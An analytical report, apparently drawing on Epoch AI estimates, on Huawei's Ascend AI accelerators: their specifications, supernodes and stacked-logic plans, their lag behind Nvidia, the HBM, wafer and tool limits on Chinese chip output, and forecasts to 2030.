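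But a Chinese company can't legally buy a B300 at $40,000. The H200 is the best Nvidia chip that the US government has allowed into China, and in October mainland sellers were asking more than 750,000 yuan per chip for H200 servers. An H200 does twice as much 8-bit arithmetic as a 950DT for about three times the price. Even allowing for the other parts in the server price, the 950DT is probably the better value on paper inside China, especially for decode. Its specifications alone would not make it competitive there without export controls and Beijing's import restrictions.

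This comparison assumes that software achieves the same share of each chip's peak speed. Nvidia's software is more mature than CANN, so for most work the gap in practice is probably wider than the table shows. Models built for the Ascend can be an exception. M4, which the Chinese developer MiniMax released in December 2026, produces 1,589 tokens per second per chip on the 950DT, and MiniMax says this matches rival models on the GB300, the B300 paired with Nvidia's own central processor (Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*).

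This is good evidence that the 950DT can serve a very large model at a useful speed, but it doesn't show that the two chips are equal, because the models are different. Radar Digital's *MiniMax M4* (2026) explains that M4 uses only 2.4% of its weights for each token and has a design that reduces its need for HBM. M4 also moves part of its KV cache to ordinary solid-state drives. The result for the Nvidia chip also depends heavily on the software. In one set of measurements that Epoch AI cites, a GB300 produced 1,920 tokens a second with one inference program and 9,228 with another. A fair test would run M4 on both chips and let each company's engineers tune the software.

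### The other Chinese designers

Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Alibaba's T-Head sell or use their own accelerators. Public data on their chips is less complete than on Huawei's, and much of it covers products the companies are already replacing.

Cambricon, which ranks second to Huawei among independent suppliers, designs chips only for AI, as Huawei does with Ascend. The other independent suppliers make chips closer to the general-purpose graphics processors from which Nvidia's accelerators developed, partly so that customers can adapt existing programs more easily. Hygon's accelerators follow AMD's programming tools. Moore Threads lists 80 gigabytes of memory and 1.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth for its S5000, which matches the bandwidth of Huawei's 950PR but has less memory. MetaX announced 144 gigabytes of memory for its C600, the same as Huawei's 950DT.

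Baidu and Alibaba can design chips for their own data centres first. In November 2025, Baidu announced that its chip unit, Kunlunxin, would release the M100, for inference, in 2026 and the M300, for both training and inference, in 2027, along with supernodes of 256 and then 512 chips. Like Huawei, it plans to match chips to particular work and join more of them together. The 2025 accelerator from Alibaba's T-Head had 96 gigabytes of memory, as much as Nvidia's H20. T-Head's newer Zhenwu M890 is already running MiniMax's M4, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in a supernode, according to 科创板日报's *MiniMax发布3T级开源旗舰M4 已在国产芯片超节点上推理部署* (2026), so Huawei is not the only Chinese company whose hardware can serve a model of that size.

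None of these published figures indicates a chip with arithmetic performance close to the B300's. These companies also depend largely on the same Chinese foundry and memory makers as Huawei, so they face similar limits on transistor density and bandwidth, however good their designs are.

### Joining weak chips into supernodes

A large model doesn't fit on one chip. M4 has 2.74 trillion weights, which take up about 1,370 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so it needs at least ten 950DTs or five B300s to hold them. The chips must exchange results many times for every token, and slow links delay this exchange. A supernode's fast links reduce the delay, and Huawei, which has made telecommunications networks for three decades, uses them to make up for its weaker individual chips.

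Huawei's first widely sold system, the CloudMatrix 384, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. It delivers 300 PFLOPS, compared with about 180 for Nvidia's 72-chip NVL72 rack. Each Ascend has a slower link than a Blackwell chip (0.4 terabytes a second against 0.9), but both systems' networks are non-blocking, meaning every chip can send data at full speed at the same time, wherever the data is going. Comparing the two systems is therefore reasonably fair, and Huawei's has more total computing power because it uses more than five times as many chips. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of these systems by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

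The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Huawei scheduled for the end of 2026, joins up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. At that size Huawei can't provide a non-blocking network, so it arranges the chips in levels:

- 64 chips share a rack.
- 16 racks form a pod of 1,024 chips.
- Another layer of switches joins eight pods into the full system.

Neighbouring chips in Huawei's system have short, fast connections, but data travelling between distant pods passes through several shared switches and can meet congestion at any of them. Huawei's advertised link speed, about 1 terabyte a second in each direction, is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Nvidia's figure of 0.9 terabytes a second is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with the rest of its rack even when the other 71 chips are doing the same. The bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the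 other half, would settle the comparison, but Huawei hasn't published it.

Xu nevertheless compared the Atlas 950 with Nvidia's Rubin rack and claimed 56.8 times as many processors and 6.7 times the computing power. Nvidia was then counting each of Rubin's two dies separately and calling the rack NVL144. It now counts packages and calls the rack NVL72, and by that count the Atlas 950 has about 114 times as many processors. By Xu's figure for computing power, about seven Rubin racks would match one Atlas 950, which fills 160 cabinets and 1,000 square metres.

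Whether the larger fast network makes up for this depends on the model. Many leading models consist of hundreds of smaller neural networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. A supernode can spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip holds less and all of them contribute memory bandwidth. The messages between experts are frequent but tiny (Huawei says 96% are two bytes long), so the delay in sending a message matters more than the link's bandwidth. This suits an Atlas 950 well if the software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips, but the system would be much less suited to a job in which all 8,192 chips repeatedly exchange large blocks of data.

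High power use is the clearest disadvantage of Huawei's system. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws about four times as much electricity as Nvidia's Blackwell NVL72 while doing about 1.7 times as much arithmetic, so each operation takes more than twice the energy. Part of the difference comes from the older manufacturing process and part from the network. Copper cables can join two cabinets at most, so Huawei needs optical links, which use power to convert electrical signals to light and back.

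Nvidia's chips are also quickly becoming more efficient, although the size of the gain depends on the test. Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell in one comparison and 30 times as much in another, which used a DeepSeek model on long programming tasks (IT之家's *DeepSeek-V4-PRO AI测试* (2026)). China can tolerate a large efficiency gap where power is cheap, but the gap still adds to electricity costs, which provinces help offset with discounts for data centres that use domestic chips.

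Large systems also break down more often. If each chip and its links failed once in ten years on average, a group of 72 chips would have a failure about every 51 days, and a group of 8,192 about every 11 hours. Nvidia's customers have the same problem when they train on thousands of chips, but they need far fewer chips for a given amount of arithmetic, and copper links inside the rack fail less often than optical ones. Huawei tries to solve this by detecting a fault in an optical path within about 100 nanoseconds and switching to another path before the fault disrupts the program. Xu said that this and redesigned components had made Huawei's optical links 100 times more reliable, but he did not give the failure rates behind the claim.

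Huawei now seems to prefer smaller supernodes. In 2025 it planned to join 15,488 Ascend 960s. In September 2026 it announced a 960 supernode with a maximum of 4,096, according to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*, a report from Huawei's conference. The new system has half as many chips as the Atlas 950 but offers about the same FP8 performance, 8 exaflops. Huawei promises 99.8% availability, which allows about 17 hours of interruption a year. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, still described clusters of 15,488 chips a few days later, so the maximum size isn't entirely settled.

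Huawei also said that its network lets a cluster of 100,000 chips achieve 35% of its peak arithmetic rate in practice, up from 20%. If customers see the same improvement, they would get 75% more work from the same hardware, a gain nearly as large as that from a new generation of chips. But Huawei wants to sell the network, so it has an incentive to choose a flattering example, and it has not released enough detail for outsiders to repeat the measurement.

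### LogicFolding

Supernodes spread work over more chips, whereas LogicFolding is Huawei's plan for making each chip more powerful without better lithography. It stacks two layers of logic and divides the circuits between them. SMIC's transistors stay the same size, but nearly twice as many fit on each square millimetre of the package. Some signals also travel a shorter distance because they can pass between layers instead of crossing the die, which saves power and allows a faster clock.

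The layers need so many connections between them that the solder bumps used to join layers in ordinary HBM are too large. Huawei therefore has to use hybrid bonding, in which tiny copper pads on the two surfaces fuse directly. Chinese companies are strong in chip packaging, and the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its storage chips. But memory runs cool and tolerates some defects, while two layers of an AI chip produce hundreds of watts of heat, and the heat from the buried layer has to escape through the other one.

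Huawei is starting with phones. It reports that its first folded Kirin phone processor, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor, uses 41% less power and has a 13% higher peak clock speed. Phone chips are easier to start with because they draw about 10 watts and their dies are small. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre dies work, about half of the stacks made from two of them will have two good layers. At the same flaw density, only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies work, and the share of good stacks drops to between 1% and 2%. These figures assume the factory doesn't test dies before bonding them. It can avoid much of the loss by testing them and stacking only those that work, but it then has to bond dies one by one, which is slower, and each failed bond ruins two good dies.

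The first Ascend with LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030. Huawei hopes to reach the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Stacking two layers of its current logic wouldn't be enough, so it would need denser circuits, a third layer or both. The chip would still trail a true 1.4-nanometre chip in power use, yield and cost. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in its Feynman generation, which it expects to ship in 2028, and can start with TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. LogicFolding may let China keep improving its chips after 2030, but Nvidia can also keep improving its own.

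### How far behind Huawei is

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It bases this on the three main ways to put more transistors in a package: shrinking them, making dies larger and adding more dies. The gains from each method multiply, and Nvidia can use all three.

Huawei has little room to shrink its transistors. The 950 and 960 use the same SMIC process, and the one expected for the 970 increases transistor density by only about 20%. The 970 is supposed to be 3.6 times as fast as the 950 at FP8, so the remaining threefold gain has to come mostly from putting more silicon in each package. That raises the risk of flaws and makes each failed package more expensive. TSMC is expanding its packages too, from 5.5 times the maximum size of a single die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028, and its transistors will remain about twice as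 dense as SMIC's. With two stacked layers, Nvidia's Feynman would have nearly four times the 970's density.

Epoch AI made this estimate before Huawei moved the 960DT from the fourth quarter of 2027 to the first. One way to test whether the change matters is to match each planned Ascend with a roughly equivalent Nvidia chip and count the years between them.

| Measure | Nvidia chip | Roughly equal Ascend | Lag |
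|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 arithmetic | H100, 2022: 2 PFLOPS | 960DT, early 2027: 2 PFLOPS | More than 4 years |
| FP4 arithmetic | B300, 2025: 13.5 PFLOPS | 970, 2028: 14 PFLOPS | About 3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | B200, late 2024: 8 TB/s | 960DT, early 2027: 9.6 TB/s | A little over 2 years |

Epoch AI's range still holds for arithmetic speed. The earlier date shortens the lag at FP8 by nine months, but it is still more than four years. It also roughly halves the FP4 gap Epoch AI expected for most of 2027, from 17.5 times to about 9 times, because Rubin will compete with the 960DT instead of the 950. That is still more than today's 6.75 times, so Nvidia's lead grows either way. Huawei hasn't brought forward the 970 or 980, and even the 980, in 2029, would have less FP4 speed than Rubin has in 2026.

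A gap of three to four years looks too pessimistic for memory, at least on the published plans. If the 960DT delivers its promised bandwidth, Huawei will sell a chip better suited to decode than any Nvidia shipped before Rubin. This supports part of the more hopeful view of Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan, who wrote that packaging, optical networks and the joint design of software and hardware are narrowing the effective gap. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei competes best in large systems, but finds too little evidence from working data centres to conclude that these systems make up for its weaker chips.

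The new date is also only when Huawei expects to have the 960DT ready. The 950DT was due to reach customers in volume at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so its successor would follow within months, and the first batches may be small. Each 960DT does twice the arithmetic of a 950DT but needs twice as much fast memory, 288 gigabytes. As long as memory limits production, a factory that switches from the 950DT to the 960DT will make half as many chips and add almost nothing to China's total computing power.

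## How many accelerators can China make, and what limits the number?

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, by Epoch AI's median estimate, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, each with almost seven times the computing power on average, so the total computing power of Huawei's chips will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the main reason Huawei can't make more. Advanced logic wafers are also scarce, and a shortage of chipmaking tools makes both problems harder to fix.

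### Where Huawei's 1.5 million chips come from

Huawei doesn't publish how many accelerators it makes, so Epoch AI worked out how many chips each of Huawei's memory sources could support. The table converts those numbers to H100-equivalents, counting an Ascend 950 as about 0.5 and a 910C as about 0.8.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Cheaper memory that isn't HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
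| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM, from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Huawei's output reaches only 6% of the 23 million H100-equivalents forecast for Nvidia, even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. Chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory supply about a seventh of Huawei's computing power, which equals 0.5% of Nvidia's. Chips with foreign memory supply more than two-fifths of Huawei's computing power.

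Half of the 1.5 million chips are 950PRs, and that half is a production target. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei aimed to make roughly 750,000 of them in 2026, with full-scale shipments in the second half of the year. In October, Huawei's rotating chairman Xu Zhijun said the 950PR was on sale but the volume was still small, according to Huxiu. He may have meant small compared with demand. But if Huawei makes only half the 950PRs it planned, its total falls to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of Nvidia's.

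The 950DT figures are also more convincing as estimates of production than of deliveries, since Huawei didn't expect to supply the chip in volume until the end of the year or early 2027. Customers will compete for the first batches. The Straits Times reported that DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate.

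For the 910C, Epoch AI started with about 13 million foreign HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each and assumed that Huawei got 80% of them. It then subtracted the memory Huawei had used by the end of 2025, allowing for the loss of a fifth in packaging. The remainder would be enough for 280,000 chips. Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000. The result is sensitive to Huawei's share because it is a small difference between two large quantities. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks, the remainder would be enough for about 150,000 chips instead of 280,000.

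Timing has an even larger effect on the number of chips with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI assumed that CXMT reaches its estimated capacity only at the end of each year and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished accelerator. Together, these assumptions cut the 2026 figure by three quarters. They are reasonable for a company just starting to make HBM. Epoch AI also assumed that Huawei ships the 950DT with 96 gigabytes of memory instead of the advertised 144. With 144 gigabytes, the same Chinese HBM would supply 160,000 chips instead of 240,000.

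The smuggling figure is the least certain. Epoch AI inferred it from company revenues, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls it highly speculative.

### The foreign memory stockpile

The United States announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of that month. Between the announcement and the deadline, Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). They put China's total at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

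Patel and colleagues expected this stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI thinks it will last into 2026. Most of it is HBM2E, an older generation that suits the 910C but has too little capacity and bandwidth per stack for Huawei's newest chips, such as the 950DT. Once the stockpile runs out, production of chips with HBM will depend on how much HBM Chinese companies can make and smugglers can bring in.

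Prices suggest that the shortage has already begun. Smuggled HBM typically costs Chinese chipmakers several times what buyers elsewhere pay, according to Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Even Huawei's 910C, on sale since 2025, rose in price from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000 in September.

### CXMT's attempt to replace it

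CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. HBM is made of stacked DRAM dies, so CXMT already has much of the factory space it needs to make it. But *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that CXMT uses very little of that space for HBM.

| End of year | CXMT's DRAM wafers per month | Wafers for HBM | HBM's share |
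|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

Epoch AI bases its forecasts on these figures. The Korean newspaper ET News reported a much higher one in 2026, according to Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*. It said CXMT was converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM, which would be about 70,000 wafers a month. The lower estimate fits CXMT's accounts better, because ordinary memory brought in about 99% of its revenue in 2025.

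CXMT has a strong financial reason to keep making ordinary memory. In the first quarter of 2026, during the worldwide shortage, it earned an operating margin of about 70% while selling almost no HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM also yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. When CXMT prepared to list on the stock market, it planned to spend 29.5 billion yuan on production lines and research but named no HBM project. But state investors own more than 30% of the company, and Wang and colleagues expect the government to push it to make more HBM than profit alone would justify.

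The other difficulty is yield. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 35% of CXMT's DRAM dies for HBM are functional when they leave the wafer and about 70% of stacks survive assembly. Together, these rates imply an overall yield of about 25%. Stacking can crack or warp the thinned dies, and one bad layer can ruin a stack. If every layer carries the same risk, a 70% success rate for eight layers implies about 59% for twelve, which would reduce the overall yield to about 20%. The 144-gigabyte version of the 950DT probably needs twelve-layer stacks.

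Since that estimate, CXMT has begun producing small quantities of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's B300, according to The Information's August 2026 article *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Reuters reported in October that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, at a yield of 20% to 30% (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). SK Hynix's yield is about 70%, so it gets nearly three times as much working memory from the same number of dies. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* reported that mass production was possible in 2027.

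HBM3E made in December can't reach finished accelerators in 2026 if the process takes five months. CXMT's HBM3 was also behind schedule. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relayed Korean reports that it was still in testing and unlikely to enter mass production in 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM therefore looks optimistic for 2026. Huawei could still reach that number if a Chinese supplier began producing the 950DT's custom memory earlier, but Huawei hasn't disclosed where or how that memory is made.

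### Logic wafers and yield

SMIC makes the 950's logic dies with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. DUV light has a longer wavelength than the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light TSMC uses and can't print the finest patterns in a single exposure, so SMIC splits each pattern over several exposures, a method called multipatterning. Every extra exposure takes machine time, which reduces output, and has to line up precisely with the others, which creates more chances for flaws.

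Huawei's smaller dies reduce the damage from those flaws. In Epoch AI's example of a 137-square-millimetre phone die with a 70% yield, the defect density is −ln(0.70) ÷ 137, or about one flaw for every 384 square millimetres. The results below apply the same density to larger dies on a standard 300-millimetre wafer.

| Die area | Example | Yield | Dies that fit on a wafer | Working dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
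| 137 mm² | Phone processor | 70% | 459 | 321 |
| 400 mm² | Ascend 950 | 35% | 143 | 51 |
| 665 mm² | Ascend 910C | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| 800 mm² | Close to the maximum | 12% | 65 | 8 |

At two logic dies per chip, a wafer would supply about 25 of the 950s but seven of the 910Cs. By cutting the logic area in each chip by 40%, Huawei got more than three times as many chips from every wafer. This would have been a poor trade-off at TSMC, where larger dies yield well, but it suits Huawei because its foundry produces many defects and its customers want more chips than it can supply.

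SMIC's real yields aren't public. The bank Mizuho estimated about 30% in 2025, according to Wccftech. If that figure applied to the 910C's dies, the same formula would give a yield of about 48% for the 950's dies, so the table may be somewhat too pessimistic. The smaller die's advantage would shrink but remain large.

At these yields, Huawei would need about 3,500 wafers a month to make the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate, ignoring losses in packaging. The 430,000 910Cs would take about another 5,000 a month if SMIC made all their dies. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of US export controls, but Patel and colleagues expected it to use them up by about the middle of 2026.

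Huawei's accelerators would need 8,500 wafers a month, and estimates differ on how much of China's capacity that is. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need less than a fifth of the 2025 figure. In February 2026, Nikkei put the whole country's output of such wafers at fewer than 20,000 a month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Huawei would need more than two-fifths of that.

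SMIC also uses those wafers to make Huawei's phone processors and Cambricon's accelerators. A wafer yields far more working phone processors than accelerators. Yu Chengdong, a senior Huawei executive, said in September that China's advanced chip capacity couldn't keep up with demand, although it could cover Huawei's current phone shipments.

Huawei was still making only small numbers of the 950PR in October, even though the chip doesn't use HBM. This suggests that logic wafers, packaging or ordinary memory were limiting Huawei's output, as well as HBM. Ordinary memory is a plausible cause, since CXMT can sell it to many other buyers at high prices. Epoch AI assumes that HBM sets the limit and notes that its forecasts of output from Chinese HBM would be upper bounds if wafers or packaging ran short first.

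### Huawei's own factories

Huawei is trying to reduce its dependence on SMIC. Patel and colleagues describe a network of factories that they believe Huawei owns and staffs, and cite reporting that the factories' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026. Huawei's spending makes a large network plausible. It was the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment in 2024, spending about $7.3 billion, up from almost nothing in 2022. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Patel and colleagues say Huawei created, has raised $2.8 billion.

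But new factories need time to reach good yields, and SMIC still handled high-volume Ascend production when Patel and colleagues wrote. Yu's comments a year later don't suggest that Huawei's own factories had ended the shortage.

Nikkei's sources said China wanted to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years and add another 500,000 by 2030. If China reached the lower target, the supply of logic dies would no longer seriously limit how many Ascends it could make at today's die sizes. But future Ascends will probably each need more silicon, because SMIC is shrinking its transistors so slowly.

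### Chipmaking tools

SMIC can build more capacity without EUV machines if it can get enough DUV machines and the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects each layer. ASML's NXT:1980 family of DUV machines can make 7-nanometre chips and was still legal to sell to China in 2025, including to some SMIC sites. Chinese companies have also stockpiled foreign equipment. The lack of EUV therefore raises the cost of each wafer and limits transistor density more than it limits the number of wafers.

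Yu said in September 2026 that China still relied on DUV and was developing EUV machines. Reuters had reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. A factory machine must also expose wafers accurately, quickly and reliably, using mirrors and a light source that few companies can make. Epoch AI doesn't expect China's EUV efforts to succeed until after 2030, which would limit SMIC to a process equivalent to 5 nanometres at best until then.

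Memory makers depend less on EUV. Micron made its 1a generation of DRAM without it, and CXMT could do the same with its next generation, although Wang and colleagues expect lower yields and more difficulty scaling up production. HBM needs additional equipment to etch thousands of tiny holes through each die, fill them with copper to carry signals between layers, thin the wafers and bond the dies together. According to Epoch AI, US controls cover the tools for filling the holes and some of the tools for etching them, but many bonding tools remain uncontrolled.

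The Chinese toolmakers Naura, Maxwell and U-Preseason are developing replacements for foreign HBM assembly equipment, Tom's Hardware reported. Success would protect CXMT's assembly lines from further controls, but it wouldn't raise the low yield of the DRAM dies, which is the larger loss in Wang and colleagues' estimate. The government's rule that at least half of new equipment must be Chinese gives toolmakers customers to learn from. It may also slow chip production for a few years if their machines are less reliable than foreign ones.

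### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

Published figures for Huawei range from a few hundred thousand chips to two million for the same year, but many measure different things. Bloomberg reported Huawei's internal plans in September 2025, and RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* summarised them. The Wall Street Journal later reported how many Ascends Huawei expected to ship. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* covers all Chinese suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, deliberately used high numbers and argued that Huawei would fall far short of Nvidia even if they were right.

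| Source | What the figure counts | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Finished Huawei chips, from all sources of memory | 1.5 million |
| Huawei, through the Wall Street Journal | Ascends shipped | 1.5 million |
| Huawei, through Bloomberg | Ascend dies, including 1.2 million for 600,000 910Cs | Up to 1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 910Cs that Chinese HBM could supply | 250,000 to 300,000 |
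| DIGITIMES | High-end data-centre chips from all Chinese companies | 2.12 million, over half of them Huawei's |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Huawei chips, on aggressive assumptions | 2 million |

Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million counts dies, so it does not confirm Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips. Each 910C uses two dies, so 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 910Cs. At two dies per chip, Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips would need about 3 million dies. Huawei's projections included dies already in inventory, according to IEEE ComSoc. The 950PR explains much of the difference between the two estimates, because the plan Bloomberg described centred on the 910C.

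Patel and colleagues' much lower figure leaves out smuggled memory and chips without HBM, and assumes that the stockpile of foreign memory is empty. It is close to Epoch AI's comparable figure, the 240,000 chips attributed to Chinese HBM. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much foreign memory Huawei still had and how many chips it could make with cheaper memory.

Estimates for 2025 differed even more. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues rejected that number and estimated 805,000, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Epoch AI put the total at about 800,000 and Mizuho at more than 700,000. Kessler may have meant only what China could make by itself, while the higher estimates include chips with dies from TSMC and memory from Korea. If so, his figure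 was a better guide to China's own production than to how many accelerators Huawei's customers would receive.

Xu's comments in October and the delays in Chinese HBM suggest that Huawei will make fewer than 1.5 million chips in 2026. Even the Council on Foreign Relations' figure of 2 million chips would amount to only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power, at Epoch AI's average performance per chip, so an error in the chip count would have to be very large to change the comparison with Nvidia.

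### Cambricon and the other designers

DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. Companies other than Huawei would make about 600,000 of them if Huawei makes 1.5 million, or about a million if Huawei makes just over half. Computing power is harder to estimate because the chips vary so much. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese production at about 80%, which would mean roughly 220,000 H100-equivalents from everyone else. China's total would then be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, a little under 5% of Nvidia's.

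Cambricon had hoped to grow fastest. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that it planned to more than triple its output in 2026, but TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that competition for SMIC's wafers could prevent this. The warning now looks justified because, according to Popa, Cambricon's sales in the third quarter of 2026 missed expectations as chip supply tightened.

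Cambricon's next flagship, the 690, will also need a lot of scarce memory. Guohai Securities, a Chinese brokerage, wrote in August that the chip has two logic dies and 196 gigabytes of HBM3, about as much memory as two 96-gigabyte 950DTs. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba compete for it. More designers may lead to better chips and lower prices, but until the supply of memory and wafers grows, one company's extra accelerators will mostly use memory and wafers that another would have used.

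Sales forecasts can overstate growth in production. Morgan Stanley predicted earlier in 2026 that Chinese suppliers would sell about $21 billion of AI chips this year and supply 86% of a $67 billion market in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. By September, it had raised its forecast for the 2030 market to 646 billion yuan, or about $96 billion. When prices rise by 20% to 50% in two months, as the 950DT's did, revenue can increase sharply without any additional chips.

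### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

Huawei could make just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, according to Epoch AI. That is barely more than its estimated total for 2026, because this forecast leaves out the stockpile, smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR. Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's, which would be close to 100 million.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei's output with Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
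|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

China's memory supply grows rapidly in this forecast, but Nvidia's newer chips do much more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory. By 2028, Huawei's weaker logic therefore limits its total computing power nearly as much as its smaller memory supply does. Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, which is the more relevant measure for decode. Its total bandwidth rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Nvidia's plans for its 2028 chip are still unsettled, but Epoch AI finds that Nvidia has more than 20 times Huawei's computing power even at the extremes of Epoch's ranges.

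Huawei could exceed this forecast by making more chips without HBM. Epoch AI saw no sign of that in the company's plans, but its September roadmap includes a 960PR with only a quarter of the 960DT's memory bandwidth. If Huawei used cheaper memory in the 960PR and made 750,000 a year, as it hoped to do with the 950PR, the chips would add about 760,000 H100-equivalents. That would nearly double the 2028 forecast, but Huawei would still make less than 2% of Nvidia's total.

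If Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, it could make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. That much memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 assumes that Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times the HBM wafer capacity expected at the end of 2026, and some analysts expect only 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month in total. In the optimistic case, Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

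The calculation assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, with 384 gigabytes of memory and 16 PFLOPS of 4-bit arithmetic. Huawei has since published specifications with the same memory but 28 PFLOPS at 4 bits and 7.2 at 8 bits. The new specifications would raise the result by three-quarters for 4-bit work and, if the earlier 8-bit speed was meant to be half the 4-bit speed, lower it by about a tenth for 8-bit work. SMIC or Huawei's own factories would also have to supply the logic for 3 million to 4.5 million of these much larger chips.

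If all of that succeeded, Huawei's output in 2030 would be between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia is shipping in 2026. That would give China a large domestic supply of computing power by today's standards, though Nvidia would probably be much further ahead by then.

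## Can Chinese developers build leading models without Nvidia?

Chinese developers have trained large models from start to finish on Chinese chips, and they use these chips to run some of their most widely used models. There is still little evidence that they have trained any of the country's best models this way. DeepSeek reportedly plans to try in 2027.

Developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, which takes the most computing power, the model learns patterns from huge amounts of data. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions. A company can do both on Nvidia's chips and still truthfully announce that the finished model runs on Chinese ones. As of June 2026, Shen knew of no top Chinese model pre-trained on domestic chips, although many developers used them for inference, which means running a finished model (*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, 2026).

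### Moving a model from CUDA to CANN

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a programming library that hides many of the hardware details. Huawei supplies an adapter that redirects PyTorch's calls from Nvidia's CUDA to its own CANN. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model for understanding and generating images that its developers trained and ran entirely on Ascend chips. Because they loaded the adapter at the start of each program, they didn't have to rewrite the lines that mention CUDA. They still had to deal with differences in which operations were available, how those operations behaved and the memory on each chip.

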